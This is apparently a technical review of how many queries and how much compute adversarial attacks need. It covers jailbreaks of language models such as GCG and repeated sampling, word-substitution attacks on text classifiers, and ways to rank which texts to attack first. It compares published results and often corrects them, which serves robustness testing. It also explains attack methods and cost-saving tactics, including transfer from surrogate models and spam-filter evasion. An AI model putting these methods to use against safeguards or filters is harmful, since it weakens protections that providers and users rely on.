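The last column is easy to misread because half the gain is 2.5 points for repeated sampling but only about a third of a point for rewriting. A fixed target gives a fairer comparison. According to the fitted curves, repeated sampling reaches a score of 5 after about 520 trillion FLOPs and GCG after about 11,700 trillion. The other two attacks start above 5.

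An answer can also score high without being useful. When GPT-5 graded only how closely each answer matched the content requested, on a scale from 0 to 10, the ceilings fell to between 1.46 (GCG) and 5.38 (repeated sampling). If an attacker needs that content, these curves understate the effort required.

Wang and colleagues' curve also implies that each attack has a maximum success rate that more computing cannot raise, whereas Howe and colleagues' straight line implies that enough computing eventually brings the success rate close to 100%. Both formulas fit the data they came from, but their predictions differ at budgets that nobody tested.

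Both jailbreak studies found that difficulty varies with the type of request. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computing templates needed to succeed on half the requests of a type varied roughly fivefold between types, with harassment and cybercrime at opposite ends. They suspect that safety training data covers some types far better than others. Wang and colleagues divided 200 requests into four types and found that misinformation was usually the easiest to obtain, though they assigned the types crudely, by keyword. An attacker can see a request's type without querying the model, and so could use it to choose inputs. This doesn't help someone who wants one particular answer, but a tester who only wants many successes could start with the easier types.

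### Are larger models harder to attack?

Attacks on larger models almost always take more FLOPs if the attacker has to run the target, because each query takes more compute. GCG uses 20 times as many FLOPs on the largest Qwen2.5 model in Ehghaghi and colleagues' table as on the smallest. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, which accounts for most of the increase. By a rough calculation, GCG needed only about one and a half to two times as many steps on the larger model.

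The FLOPs needed for templates rise just 2.8-fold, largely because the totals include the model that judges the answers, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. The small rise therefore doesn't show that size offers little protection against attacks that need little compute. An answer from the smallest Qwen2.5 takes at most about 0.3 trillion FLOPs, so nearly all of the 8.2 trillion in the table must come from the judge. Without the judge, the compute would grow at least about as fast as the model. The absolute numbers also need some caution, because the paper gives the judge's input as around 2,000 tokens, which would take some 32 trillion FLOPs per call, more than the reported total.

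Model size had a much weaker effect on success rates. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 73% against the largest. The rates were 99% and 97% for rewriting, and 99% and 94% for templates.

Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of size when they used rewriting against Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ceilings were all between 9.8 and 9.95, and reaching half the gain took 1,093, 930 and 1,027 trillion FLOPs, respectively. Surprisingly, the FLOPs don't rise with size, but the totals include the model that does the rewriting, which may account for much of the compute.

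Differences between model families were far larger. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters started at a score of 1.4 and levelled off at 7.3, whereas Gemma 3 with 4 billion started at 9.4. Llama 3.2 was also much harder to attack than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which started at 9.1. This shows that a smaller model can be harder to attack, although the two Llama models are different releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

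There is little evidence on how word changes affect models of different sizes within a single family. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using BAE, an attack that replaces words with suggestions from BERT. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for both the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 (from 59% to 42%) and the 11-billion-parameter version (from 69% to 52%). These drops correspond to attack success rates of 29% and 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

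Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may sometimes be more sensitive, because the 11-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than its smaller relatives on the same altered questions. But the attack chose those changes to fool the largest model, which would therefore be expected to lose the most accuracy whatever its size. Their Qwen2 results don't settle the question either, because they list a drop of 22 points for the 7-billion-parameter model in one table and 5 points in another, under what should be the same conditions. The smaller drop matches the one they report for this model when the attack targeted a different model, so it may be a copying error. The study gives no query counts, so it can't show whether attacking the larger models took more search.

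Query counts from other studies don't support a general rule about model size. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of attack, Qwen2.5 models took about the same number at every size, and DistilBERT and Llama 3 differed by only five queries.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a run over 200 requests took 0.5 to 1 hour on one GPU with rewriting or templates, and 3 to 10 hours with GCG, depending on the model's size. At an illustrative price of $1 per GPU-hour, even GCG would cost 1.5 to 5 cents per request. These figures are for models with at most 8 billion parameters, though. Running time also doesn't follow FLOPs exactly, because a GPU can test many candidates at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time.

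Someone attacking a commercial service pays the listed price per query and the provider pays for the computing, so a larger model costs the attacker more only if the provider charges more for it. The attacker can also run the computationally heavy search on a small surrogate model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 and sent the results to a Qwen3 model 16 times its size, the attack worked on 15% of requests. The success rate then levelled off, so further search on the surrogate would probably have added little.

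## The case for a cheaper search within each text

On a long film review, TextFooler uses about 215 queries to rank the words and changes about 13 of them. Researchers who favour a more efficient search want to cut that waste. This saves queries on every text, whether or not the attack succeeds, and testers don't have to guess in advance which texts are weak. They can also keep a random sample, so the results still describe ordinary texts. In the formula for queries per success, (q + s) / r, a more efficient search lowers q, the average number of queries per text, and leaves s, the number of queries used to choose texts, at zero.

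The argument depends on r, the attack success rate, not falling. A search that skips queries will sometimes miss a change that would have worked, and then r falls along with q. Some methods need a lot of preparation that is not counted in their average number of queries. A method can also look efficient only because the methods it is compared with were tested under stricter rules.

### BinarySelect

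Greedy ranking deletes one word at a time. BinarySelect, the halving method of Ghosh and Rusert, deletes half of the text at a time and continues with whichever half matters more to the classifier. Take an invented review of eight words, "The story drags but the acting is superb", which a classifier scores as 0.90 positive. BinarySelect finds its most important word with six further queries:

| Part removed | Positive score without it |
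|---|---|
| The story drags but | 0.97 |
| the acting is superb | 0.10 |
| the acting | 0.85 |
| is superb | 0.25 |
| is | 0.89 |
| superb | 0.30 |

Removing the second half lowers the score most, so the search splits that half, then splits "is superb", and reaches "superb". It keeps all the scores in a tree, with the whole review at the top and each part branching into its two halves. If replacing "superb" doesn't change the answer, the search returns to the unsplit part with the lowest score, which is "the acting". It needs only two more queries to choose between those two words, because the tree already holds the other scores.

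The number of queries for the first word follows from the halving. After k splits, a text of n words is down to n / 2^k words, so the search reaches a single word when 2^k = n, or k = log₂ n. Each split takes two queries, which gives

queries for the first word ≈ 2 log₂ n.

For a review of 215 words this is about 15.5. Ghosh and Rusert measured slightly more when they ran the search on 1,000 long film reviews and 1,000 short news items, using ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT:

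| | Long film reviews | Short news items |
|---|---|---|
| BinarySelect, first word | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| BinarySelect, first ten words | 57.0 | 35.9 |
| Greedy ranking, any number of words | 230.6 | 39.5 |

BinarySelect saves many queries on the reviews but very few on the news items, because each news item has only about 40 words to rank.

Halving can also lead the search into the wrong half of a text. If "superb" and "dull" are in the same half, removing that half may barely change the score, and the search then continues in the other half. On 583 of the 1,000 film reviews, the word that greedy ranking put first was not among BinarySelect's first ten. Ten words picked at random missed it on 921 reviews, so halving does better than chance, but its ranking is much rougher than the greedy one.

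BinarySelect uses fewer queries than greedy search, but fewer of its attacks succeed. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with at most 15 changed words, BinarySelect averaged 150 queries and greedy search 222, a reduction of 32%. BERT kept 52.6% accuracy after the BinarySelect attack, about 5 points more than the 47.2% it kept after the greedy one. Per successful attack, BinarySelect used 25% fewer queries (318 against 422). Against DistilBERT, the drop in effectiveness was much larger. The success rate was 67% with greedy search and 51% with BinarySelect, which used only 11% fewer queries per success. The comparison is fair, since both searches used the same WordNet synonyms and BinarySelect needs no training.

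BinarySelect's worst case is a text in which the attacker has to change many words. A tree over n words has n single words and n − 1 larger parts, so searching the whole tree takes about 2n queries, while greedy ranking takes n. When Ghosh and Rusert let the attack change any number of words, BinarySelect used more queries than greedy search in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Against BERT on long film reviews, it used about 784 queries per success, compared with 601 for greedy search. When the attack could change at most five words, BinarySelect used 757 queries per success, compared with 1,212 for greedy search.

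The best search therefore depends on how hard a text is to attack, which weakens the claim that a search that uses fewer queries needs no predictions. Ghosh and Rusert tested this with an imaginary attacker who knows how many words each review will need. The attacker uses halving when the number is 30 or less and greedy ranking otherwise. This cut the average against DistilBERT from 407 queries to 341 with no loss of effectiveness. When they replaced the perfect knowledge with a rule based on the classifier's confidence in the original text, the average rose to around 420, slightly worse than using greedy search every time.

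### Hybrid and Dynamic Select

Belde and colleagues tried to keep BinarySelect's low query count without missing the words it misses. Their Hybrid Select splits a text into N parts instead of two, continues with the part whose removal lowers the score most, and switches to word-by-word ranking once that part is short enough, usually a tenth of the text. With N = 3, a 200-word review shrinks to about 67 words, then 22, then 7. That takes nine queries, and testing the last seven words individually brings the total to 16. BinarySelect needs about as many queries to find its first word, but by then Hybrid Select has compared seven neighbouring words directly. A sentence-level version first removes each sentence in turn, so that no split falls mid-sentence.

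Dynamic Select chooses N by the length of the text. Belde and colleagues divided a separate validation set into five length groups and kept whichever N had used the fewest queries in each. For film reviews of up to 600 words, this was N = 3. The query averages leave out these validation runs, although an attacker would have to run them too. Dynamic Select alone brought little benefit. On long film reviews, it averaged 456 queries against DistilBERT, compared with 425 for greedy search.

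The paper covers four datasets and six models, and its headline result is a reduction of up to 25.82% in queries. Its example is a drop from 484 queries to 362 against DistilBERT. However, 484 is the average for BinarySelect, which used more queries than greedy search in this test. Greedy search, the usual method, averaged 425, so the reduction relative to it is 15%. The table shows the same comparison for all six models on long film reviews, using the sentence-level version with N = 3. As in the paper, the averages cover only successful attacks.

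| Target model | BinarySelect | Greedy | Sentence-level hybrid | Change from greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 484 | 425 | 362 | −15% |
| DeBERTa | 372 | 303 | 302 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 652 | 593 | 443 | −25% |
| GPT-Neo | 583 | 462 | 445 | −4% |
| T5 | 480 | 412 | 368 | −11% |
| Llama 3 | 547 | 430 | 454 | +6% |

Averaged over the six models, the hybrid uses about 23% fewer queries than BinarySelect but only 8% fewer than greedy search. On Llama 3, where each query takes by far the most computing, none of the three sentence-level versions beats greedy search (they average 436 to 459 queries). Combining Hybrid and Dynamic Select does best on Llama 3, with 415 queries, 3% fewer than greedy search. The same combination did badly elsewhere, succeeding on only 69% of reviews against GPT-2, compared with 90% for greedy search. Belde and colleagues tested Llama 3 on only two of the four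 datasets, so these results are only weak evidence about large models in general.

On short film reviews of about 20 words, the word-level hybrid used 17 to 25% fewer queries than greedy search on all five models tested. The paper does not explain these savings, which are odd. A tenth of 20 words is two words, so the hybrid should behave almost like plain splitting, which saved no queries against DistilBERT on the same reviews.

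All the searches used the same synonyms, but the hybrids changed more of the text. Against Llama 3 on long reviews, the sentence-level versions altered 10 to 11% of the words, compared with 7% for greedy search. The hybrids therefore achieved some of their query savings by producing cruder adversarial examples.

The hybrid does much better when the attacker may change only a few words. The next table uses the paper's figures for DistilBERT on long film reviews. Each cell gives the success rate and the number of queries per success, this time including queries from failed attacks.

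| Words the attack may change | Greedy | BinarySelect | Sentence-level hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18%, about 1,290 | 13%, about 380 | 13%, about 400 |
| 5 | 27%, about 930 | 18%, about 380 | 19%, about 360 |
| 15 | 56%, about 500 | 37%, about 380 | 40%, about 320 |
| No limit | 99%, about 440 | 98%, about 510 | 98%, about 380 |

When an attack can change at most three words, greedy search still ranks all 215, and the lower-query searches need less than a third as many queries per successful attack. This reduction is much larger than the headline figure and is the best evidence for the approach.

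The success rates in the same table matter more to a tester than to an attacker. An attacker who wants many adversarial examples and has plenty of reviews can accept a success rate of 13%. A tester who wants to know how often changing three words can fool DistilBERT would still have a random sample, but would overstate the model's robustness by reporting 13% when greedy search finds at least 18%.

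### Reusing what earlier attacks found

BinarySelect and the hybrids search each text without using what they found in earlier ones. Yet reviews share a vocabulary, and a substitute that lowered the score in one review may well do so in the next. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) builds on the observation that even failed queries contain information about which words and replacements to try.

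Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, turned this into a running record. Each time the attack replaces a word, it notes how far the score fell. When the same word turns up in a later text with the same label, the attack looks up its substitutes and finds the one that stands 30% of the way down the list by average fall. It then tests only the substitutes that did significantly better than this benchmark, using a standard statistical test:

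t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c² / n_c + s_b² / n_b)

Here m is the average fall, s² is the variance of the fall, and n is the number of records. The letters c and b stand for the candidate and the benchmark. A candidate with a high average but only a few records that vary widely has a low t, so the attack skips it.

The record starts empty and fills during the attack, so the reported averages include the queries made while it was filling. Across three models and three datasets, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler, with a similar list of synonyms. Against BERT on long film reviews, the average fell from 694 queries to 502, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was 11.7% instead of 11.2%. About 215 of the 502 queries must come from ranking the words, which BufferSearch still does one word at a time. Lv and colleagues describe methods that rank words with fewer queries as complementary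 to their own.

They also tested a search that picks its changes at random. It averaged only 125 queries on long reviews but left BERT with 62.8% accuracy, so they dismissed it as ineffective. If their averages include failed attacks, however, random search needed only about 405 queries per successful attack, compared with about 576 for BufferSearch. A good reason to reject random search would be that it changed 10.7% of the words, while BufferSearch changed 4.2%.

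An attacker can also avoid testing near-duplicates within a single text. "The acting is wonderful" and "the acting is marvellous" will probably get similar scores, so one query may be enough for both. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, found such duplicates by hashing. A sentence encoder turns each candidate text into a vector, and the method records on which side of five random dividing planes the vector lies. The five yes-or-no answers sort the candidates into at most 32 groups, and the attack queries one candidate from each. For two vectors at an angle θ, the probability of landing in the same group is

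(1 − θ / 180°)^5,

which is 75% at 10 degrees and 3% at 90 degrees. The method sorts the candidates 15 times with different planes and keeps the sorting with the fewest groups.

The attack ranks each word by the largest fall in score among its groups, multiplied by a weight from a second model. This small neural network learned from other labelled texts which words matter for sentiment. Maheshwary and colleagues trained this network on Yelp reviews to attack a classifier of film reviews, so the attacker doesn't need the target's training data.

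Maheshwary and colleagues report 75% fewer queries, but that figure is an average over four competing attacks, including the genetic and particle-swarm attacks, which use thousands or tens of thousands of queries per long review. Against BERT, their method used 34% fewer queries than TextFooler on long film reviews (750 rather than 1,130) and 12% fewer on a task with sentences of about ten words. The success rate on long reviews hardly changed, at 98.4% compared with 98.8%. They gave their method the same synonyms and constraints as each competing attack, so looser rules can't explain the reduction in queries.

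The query count leaves out the work of training the second model and running the sentence encoder on every candidate for every word. When the target is as small as BERT, this work could use up much of the computing saved by making fewer queries, though the paper still reports attacks that were about 50% faster on average.

When Maheshwary and colleagues removed both parts of the ranking and changed words in random order, the average number of queries on long reviews fell further, from 563 to 508. But the success rate dropped from 96.4% to 90.5%, and the share of words changed rose from 7.5% to 13.3%. Yoo and colleagues had similarly found a year earlier that a good ranking mainly keeps the changes small.

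### Learning before the attack

An attacker who can learn useful substitutions in advance may hardly need to search. Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, used a classifier's training data to work out which words and substitutions to prefer. One version of their attack uses these preferences to change a text without sending any queries. They report that another version, which uses the preferences to guide a search, needs 10 to 500 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. This approach relies on training data, which a developer testing their own model has but an outside attacker usually doesn't.

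The lowest query count comes from Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. Their attack on sentiment classifiers works from two ready-made dictionaries of substitutions, one for making positive reviews look negative and one for the reverse. The score of each substitution is roughly

score = C + L + F − S.

C is how far the substitution lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and F is how often the substitution has changed the classifier's answer. L estimates the substitution's separate contribution when several words change at once, and S is a penalty for changing the meaning. The attack applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the answer changes or it has made 30 substitutions, and then reverses any that were unnecessary.

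Against BERT on film reviews, the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries. The closest competitor, which learns which words matter from a separate set of texts, averaged 39.26. The attack reaches 27.49 only after adjusting its scores by attacking 2,000 earlier reviews. Without that practice it averages 29.11, so about 58,000 queries of practice save fewer than two queries per review. The practice attacks also produce adversarial examples, so those queries are not wasted if the attacker wants as many examples as possible.

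Building the dictionaries takes far more queries. Enhos and colleagues took 200 common words, found 100 reviews containing each, and attacked every review until they had 100 successes. They put the total at about 100,000 successful attacks, although 200 × 100 × 100 is two million. Even 100,000 attacks need at least 100,000 queries, all of which go to the target model in the main version of the method. TextFooler averaged 107 queries per review in the same test, so the dictionaries save about 78 per review and reduce the total only after about 1,300 reviews. Compared with the closest competitor, they reduce it only after nearly 10,000 reviews. Enhos and colleagues call the preparation negligible per attack, which is true only for someone who attacks the same model on a very large scale.

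A dictionary built on a different model largely avoids this problem. When Enhos and colleagues collected the substitutions from a similar model, the attack still succeeded on 97.7% of reviews, with 31.2 queries on average. An attacker can do all the preparation on their own computer and send the target only about 31 queries per review. This result is more useful than the record of 27.49 queries for someone who has to avoid detection. The attack even worked between models with quite different designs. Substitutions from BERT fooled an older type of neural network on 96.8% of reviews, with 35.3 queries.

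The comparison with other attacks is unreliable, though. Enhos and colleagues ran each of the other attacks with its own settings, so the constraints differ. Their average of 107 queries for TextFooler is also far below the 694 to 1,134 in other papers that attacked BERT on long film reviews. They had fine-tuned their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easy to fool. The figure of 27.49 therefore can't be compared with query counts from other papers. The altered reviews seem to keep their meaning better than many adversarial texts do. On average, five English teachers gave 95.6% of them the original sentiment, though they often found the wording clunky.

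All of these searches use the model's scores. An attacker who sees only labels usually has nothing to rank or record, although Guo and colleagues' LBA shows that a better search can still save queries in that setting.

### Failed attacks under a cheaper search

Using fewer queries per text doesn't reduce the number of failures, and it can increase the share of queries they use. When Belde and colleagues attacked DistilBERT with a limit of three changed words, failed attacks used five out of six queries under greedy search. With the sentence-level hybrid, successful attacks average 34 queries and failed ones 54, but failures are nearly seven times as common, so they use about 91% of the total. An attacker who could skip every failure would need about a twelfth as many queries per success with the hybrid and a sixth as many with greedy search.

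## The case for attacking the most promising texts first

When an attack may change only a few words, even an efficient search uses most of its queries on texts whose predicted label never changes. Supporters of input selection would rather skip those texts and start with the ones most likely to yield a successful attack. This suits people who want adversarial examples and don't mind which texts they come from, such as a developer collecting examples for adversarial training or a spammer who needs only a few of a thousand possible messages to pass a filter. If some texts are much harder to attack than others, the order in which these people attack them can matter more than the speed of their search.

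### A pool of easy and hard texts

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 texts, 200 are easy to attack and 800 are hard. Attacks on the easy texts average 100 queries and succeed 95% of the time, while attacks on the hard texts average 600 queries and succeed 40% of the time. Each success therefore takes about 105 queries among the easy texts and 1,500 among the hard ones.

Attacking the whole pool gives 510 successes for 500,000 queries, or 1.02 per 1,000 queries, and 96% of those queries go to the hard texts. Attacking only the easy texts gives 190 successes for 20,000 queries, or 9.5 per 1,000. To match that rate on the whole pool, a better search would have to find the same 510 successes with about a ninth of the queries. By comparison, BufferSearch, which reuses information from earlier texts, needed about two thirds as many queries as TextFooler.

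A real selector would make mistakes, and they would waste many queries. The table shows the results for an attacker who picks 200 texts from the pool at different levels of accuracy. The last column adds one query per candidate to score all 1,000.

| Easy texts among the 200 picked | Successes | Queries | Successes per 1,000 queries | With scoring queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (random picks) | 102 | 100,000 | 1.02 | not needed |
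| 100 | 135 | 70,000 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| 160 | 168 | 40,000 | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| 180 | 179 | 30,000 | 5.97 | 5.77 |
| 200 | 190 | 20,000 | 9.50 | 9.05 |

A selector whose picks are half easy finds easy texts at two and a half times the chance rate, but it doesn't quite double the yield, because the 100 hard texts it picks take 60,000 of the 70,000 queries. It also finds only 135 of the 510 possible successes. A search that halved the queries on every text would have a slightly higher yield, at 2.04 successes per 1,000 queries, and would still find all 510. With a more realistic saving of a third, the search would yield about 1.5, less than even this mediocre selector, though an attacker could use both.

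The scoring queries add little to the total here because each attack takes many queries. On short reviews, where a greedy attack may take only 40 queries, scoring ten texts for each one attacked would increase the total by a quarter.

The gain also shrinks as the attacker needs more successes. Someone who wants 400 from this pool can get only 190 from easy texts and must get the other 210 from hard ones, at 1,500 queries per success. Even with perfect selection, the total is 335,000 queries, only 15% fewer than the roughly 392,000 needed in random order.

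An attacker can also limit the queries spent on hard texts, without predicting which texts are hard, by giving up early. Suppose that every attack on an easy text ends by its 100th query and that no hard text flips that soon. An attacker who abandons each text after 100 queries then gets 190 successes from 100,000 queries, or 1.9 per 1,000. This is the same yield as the mediocre selector after scoring, with 55 more successes. Real texts don't separate so neatly, but a selector is worth building only if it can beat a simple cap on queries.

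### Scores for ranking texts

Most ranking scores measure how sure the model is about the unaltered text, on the theory that a doubtful answer takes less to overturn. Let p₁ and p₂ be the highest and second-highest probabilities that the model gives to any label, and p_k the probability of label k. Four common scores are

confidence = p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p_k²

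The attacker starts with the texts that have the lowest confidence or margin, or the highest entropy or DeepGini score. DeepGini is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) gives the formula and the usual interpretation, that an input with a higher score is more likely to be misclassified.

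With two labels, these scores all put the texts in the same order. If the probabilities are p and 1 − p, DeepGini is 2p(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, and the margin is 2p − 1, which rises steadily. The choice of score therefore makes no difference in an attack on a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative.

With more than two labels, the scores can rank texts differently. Suppose a classifier with four news topics gives one text the probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Confidence, entropy and DeepGini all rank the second text higher, because the model is less sure of it overall. The margin ranks the first text higher, because its top two probabilities differ by only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the second, so a tiny shift towards the runner-up would change the answer. An attacker who will accept any wrong label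 should probably prefer the margin. Tests of how well the scores find inputs that a model already gets wrong show no clear winner. *MetaSel* (2025) reports that DeepGini beats the other scores in most scenarios, but that the margin does better on some models and datasets.

Other scores use a loss, a number that measures how well the model is doing on its task. A convenient one for an attacker is the gap between the correct label y and its closest rival, on a logarithmic scale:

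loss = log p_y − max_{k≠y} log p_k

It reaches zero when the two are equal, and the attacker starts with the lowest values. Gradient scores instead measure how sensitive the model is to small changes in its input. If g_i is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the i-th input number, and the attacker may change every input number by up to ε, the loss can rise by roughly ε Σ|g_i|. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) reports that the vulnerability of image models grows with these gradients.

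| Score | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target per text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin, entropy, DeepGini or loss, from the target | Score-based access | 1 |
| The same scores, from a surrogate | A surrogate model | 0 |
| Gradient scores, from the target | White-box access | 1 pass with gradients |
| Gradient scores, from a surrogate | A surrogate model | 0 |
| Effort needed to attack the text on a surrogate | A surrogate model | 0 |

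Scoring a text with the target model takes one query, but an attack usually begins by querying the original text anyway, so scoring adds queries only for the texts that the attacker then decides not to attack. With label-only access, the attacker can't see the target's probabilities and has to rely on a surrogate model for the scores.

### What software testers have learned

Software testers use the same scores for test-input prioritisation. They usually have many unlabelled inputs, which the model can process with little compute but people must label by hand. As *TopoMap* (2025) explains, the aim is to find the inputs the model probably got wrong so that people can label those first. An attacker, by contrast, has labelled texts but must limit queries to the model. The testers' results are still useful because they show how well simple scores can rank texts.

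*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares many ranking methods on four image datasets and two text datasets, AG News (short news items) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries). Its measure is the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50 for random order and rises as misclassified inputs move towards the front. Ranking by plain confidence scored 85.1 on ordinary AG News texts and 90.7 on ordinary DBPedia texts, and still scored 75.8 and 82.7 on adversarial versions. On adversarial versions of three of the image datasets, it scored between 49.6 and 51.6, about the same as random order.

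The difference may arise because a text attack often stops as soon as the model's answer changes, when its confidence is still low, whereas an image attack may continue until the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The adversarial inputs in this comparison already exist. Choosing unaltered texts that an attack could alter successfully is a different task, and probably harder than detecting altered texts that fool the model.

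More elaborate scores bring little reliable benefit. In the same comparison, methods based on uncertainty had average ranks of 5.8 to 8.3, where lower is better, and recent methods designed for prioritisation had average ranks of 5.8 to 10.7. The recent methods generally used more information and computing. Researchers have also begun to study language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies confidence, entropy, margin, DeepGini and three measures of how unusual an input is to language models for code. It assumes that testers can inspect only a fixed number of cases.

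Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, rank inputs without seeing the target's probabilities. They train a surrogate to imitate the target's answers and make many slightly damaged copies of it, for example by adding random noise to its weights. An input ranks higher if the copies often disagree with the undamaged surrogate about it. The method stops testing an input once the evidence is strong enough either way, which saves computing. Rahman and Eisty also rank already altered inputs, but the same score could order unaltered texts. However, an attacker would have to count the queries used to train the surrogate.

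### How much ordering saves on images

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, measured directly how many queries an attacker saves by choosing what to attack first. They used image classifiers. In one of their harder tests, the attacker has 1,000 small photographs in ten categories, from a collection called CIFAR10, and the target has gone through adversarial training. The attacker sees the target's probabilities and holds three small image classifiers as surrogates. The attack has two phases:

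1. The attacker alters every photograph to fool the surrogates, using up to 100 small steps along their gradients. Photographs whose altered versions fool more surrogates go first, and among those, the ones that took fewer steps. The attacker sends each altered photograph to the target once, in this order. Some of them fool the target straight away.
2. The target's probabilities for the remaining photographs show how close each one came. The attacker ranks them again by the logarithmic loss defined above, and runs a full query-based attack on each, beginning with the lowest loss and starting from the altered version.

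The ranking in the first phase uses no queries to the target, and the ranking in the second adds none because the attacker already has the probabilities from the first phase.

Suya and colleagues compared this with random order, in which the attacker finishes a full attack on one image before moving to the next, and with an ideal order, worked out afterwards from how much work each image had taken. They also attacked an ordinary model trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Those attacks were harder in another way, because they had to produce the wrong label to which the model gave the lowest probability.

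| Pool | Successes wanted | Random order | Two-phase attack | Ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 1,000 images | 10 | 24,054 | 20 | 10 |
| CIFAR10, 1,000 images | 100 | 251,917 | 826 | 108 |
| ImageNet, 100 images | 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 100 images | 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

Most of the more than thousandfold reduction in queries in the first row comes from trying one altered version of every image before starting any full attack, and little of it comes from the order of the images. When Suya and colleagues sent each altered CIFAR10 image to the target once, in random order, they found ten successes after about 101 queries. Ranking the images reduced that to 20. Trying each altered image once first therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 240, and ranking the images reduced it by a further factor of five.

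On ImageNet, ranking the images seems not to have helped find the first success sooner. The ranked order took 28 queries to reach it, and random order would have taken about 25, because about three of the 100 altered images fooled the target directly.

Ranking helped much more in the second phase, especially when the attacker used the target's own loss. After the direct successes on CIFAR10, finding ten more took 26,336 queries in random order, 3,465 when the attacker ranked the images by the number of steps on the surrogates, and 1,248 when the attacker ranked them by the target's loss. Finding 100 more took 301,635, 51,962 and 6,229 queries, respectively. Ranking by the surrogates' loss or by the gap between their top two labels worked about as well as counting steps.

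Success in the first phase depended heavily on how well the surrogates matched the target. With the three ordinary surrogates, 10% of the altered images fooled the adversarially trained target directly, compared with 41% with two adversarially trained surrogates. Against an ordinary target, the direct success rate was 64% with the ordinary surrogates and 18% with the adversarially trained ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the provider trained the target can therefore pick the wrong surrogates.

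Suya and colleagues also tested selection without surrogates, which is closer to what most text attackers could do today. The attacker queries each original image once, ranks the images by the target's loss and attacks them in that order. On CIFAR10, ten successes took 1,070 queries, compared with 25,005 in random order. About 1,000 of the 1,070 must have been used to score the images, so an attacker who wanted only ten successes might have needed even fewer queries by scoring fewer images. On ImageNet, the first success took more queries than in random order (32,490 against 22,178), but ten successes took 39% fewer (257,594 against 421,365).

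Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs too closely, so that the loss on an unaltered photograph is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. The loss on an already altered image was a better guide. The same may hold for text, since modern classifiers give many ordinary reviews a probability close to 100%. If so, an attacker with one query for each text should send a version that already fools a surrogate. That version might fool the target immediately, and if it doesn't, the attacker still gets a score.

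The random-order query counts in these experiments are high partly because each CIFAR10 attack could use up to 4,000 queries. Suya and colleagues don't compare their ranking with a lower limit per image, which might save some of the same queries without any ranking.

### Moving the method to text

The second phase needs almost no change for text, because it uses only the target's probabilities. The first phase needs a different attack on the surrogate, because an attacker can't change words in small steps as they can pixels. A greedy word-swapping attack would work, and the attacker could rank the texts by how many words the attack had to change.

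Ranking texts by first attacking them on DistilBERT would take relatively little computing if the target is large. A full greedy attack on DistilBERT takes an estimated 3.5 queries' worth of computing on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If the attacker ranks ten texts for each one used against the target, that adds the equivalent of about 35 queries to an attack that averages 430. If the target is the size of DistilBERT, ranking the texts would take as much computing as attacking all of them, so it would make sense only if the attacker were short of queries but not of computing.

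The savings in queries are likely to be smaller for text than for images, at least with a greedy search. In Suya and colleagues' ImageNet attacks, among the images that needed a full attack, the tenth that took the fewest queries averaged 1,522, compared with 14,828 for the whole pool. The query count for a greedy attack on a 215-word review can't fall that far below average, because the attack uses 215 queries to rank the words before it tries any replacement.

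A search that needs fewer queries to start removes this floor. For attacks on DistilBERT with at most three changed words, the results of Belde and colleagues imply that switching from greedy search to the sentence-level hybrid and skipping every failure would cut the queries per success by about 97%, from about 1,290 to 34. This is an upper limit on what skipping failures can achieve, since it assumes a perfect selector that needs no queries. The hybrid also succeeds on fewer reviews. Still, the result suggests that supporters of input selection should also want a search that uses few queries, because otherwise the fixed number of queries needed to rank words uses up much of what they save.

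### Counting zero gradients

Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, propose a score that an attacker can compute without querying the target. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the input, clip it, and count the zeros:

zero gradient percentage = 100 × (number of zero components) / (number of components)

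Inputs with a low percentage of zero gradient components tend to be more vulnerable. Intuitively, a small change to a component with zero gradient doesn't help the attacker, so an input with few zeros has more components that are useful to change.

Karunanayake and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument about a linear model. A simple version of such an argument assumes that clipping turns any gradient smaller than some threshold τ into zero. In a linear classifier with two labels, the gradient for component i has size

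|g_i| = (1 − p) |w_i|,

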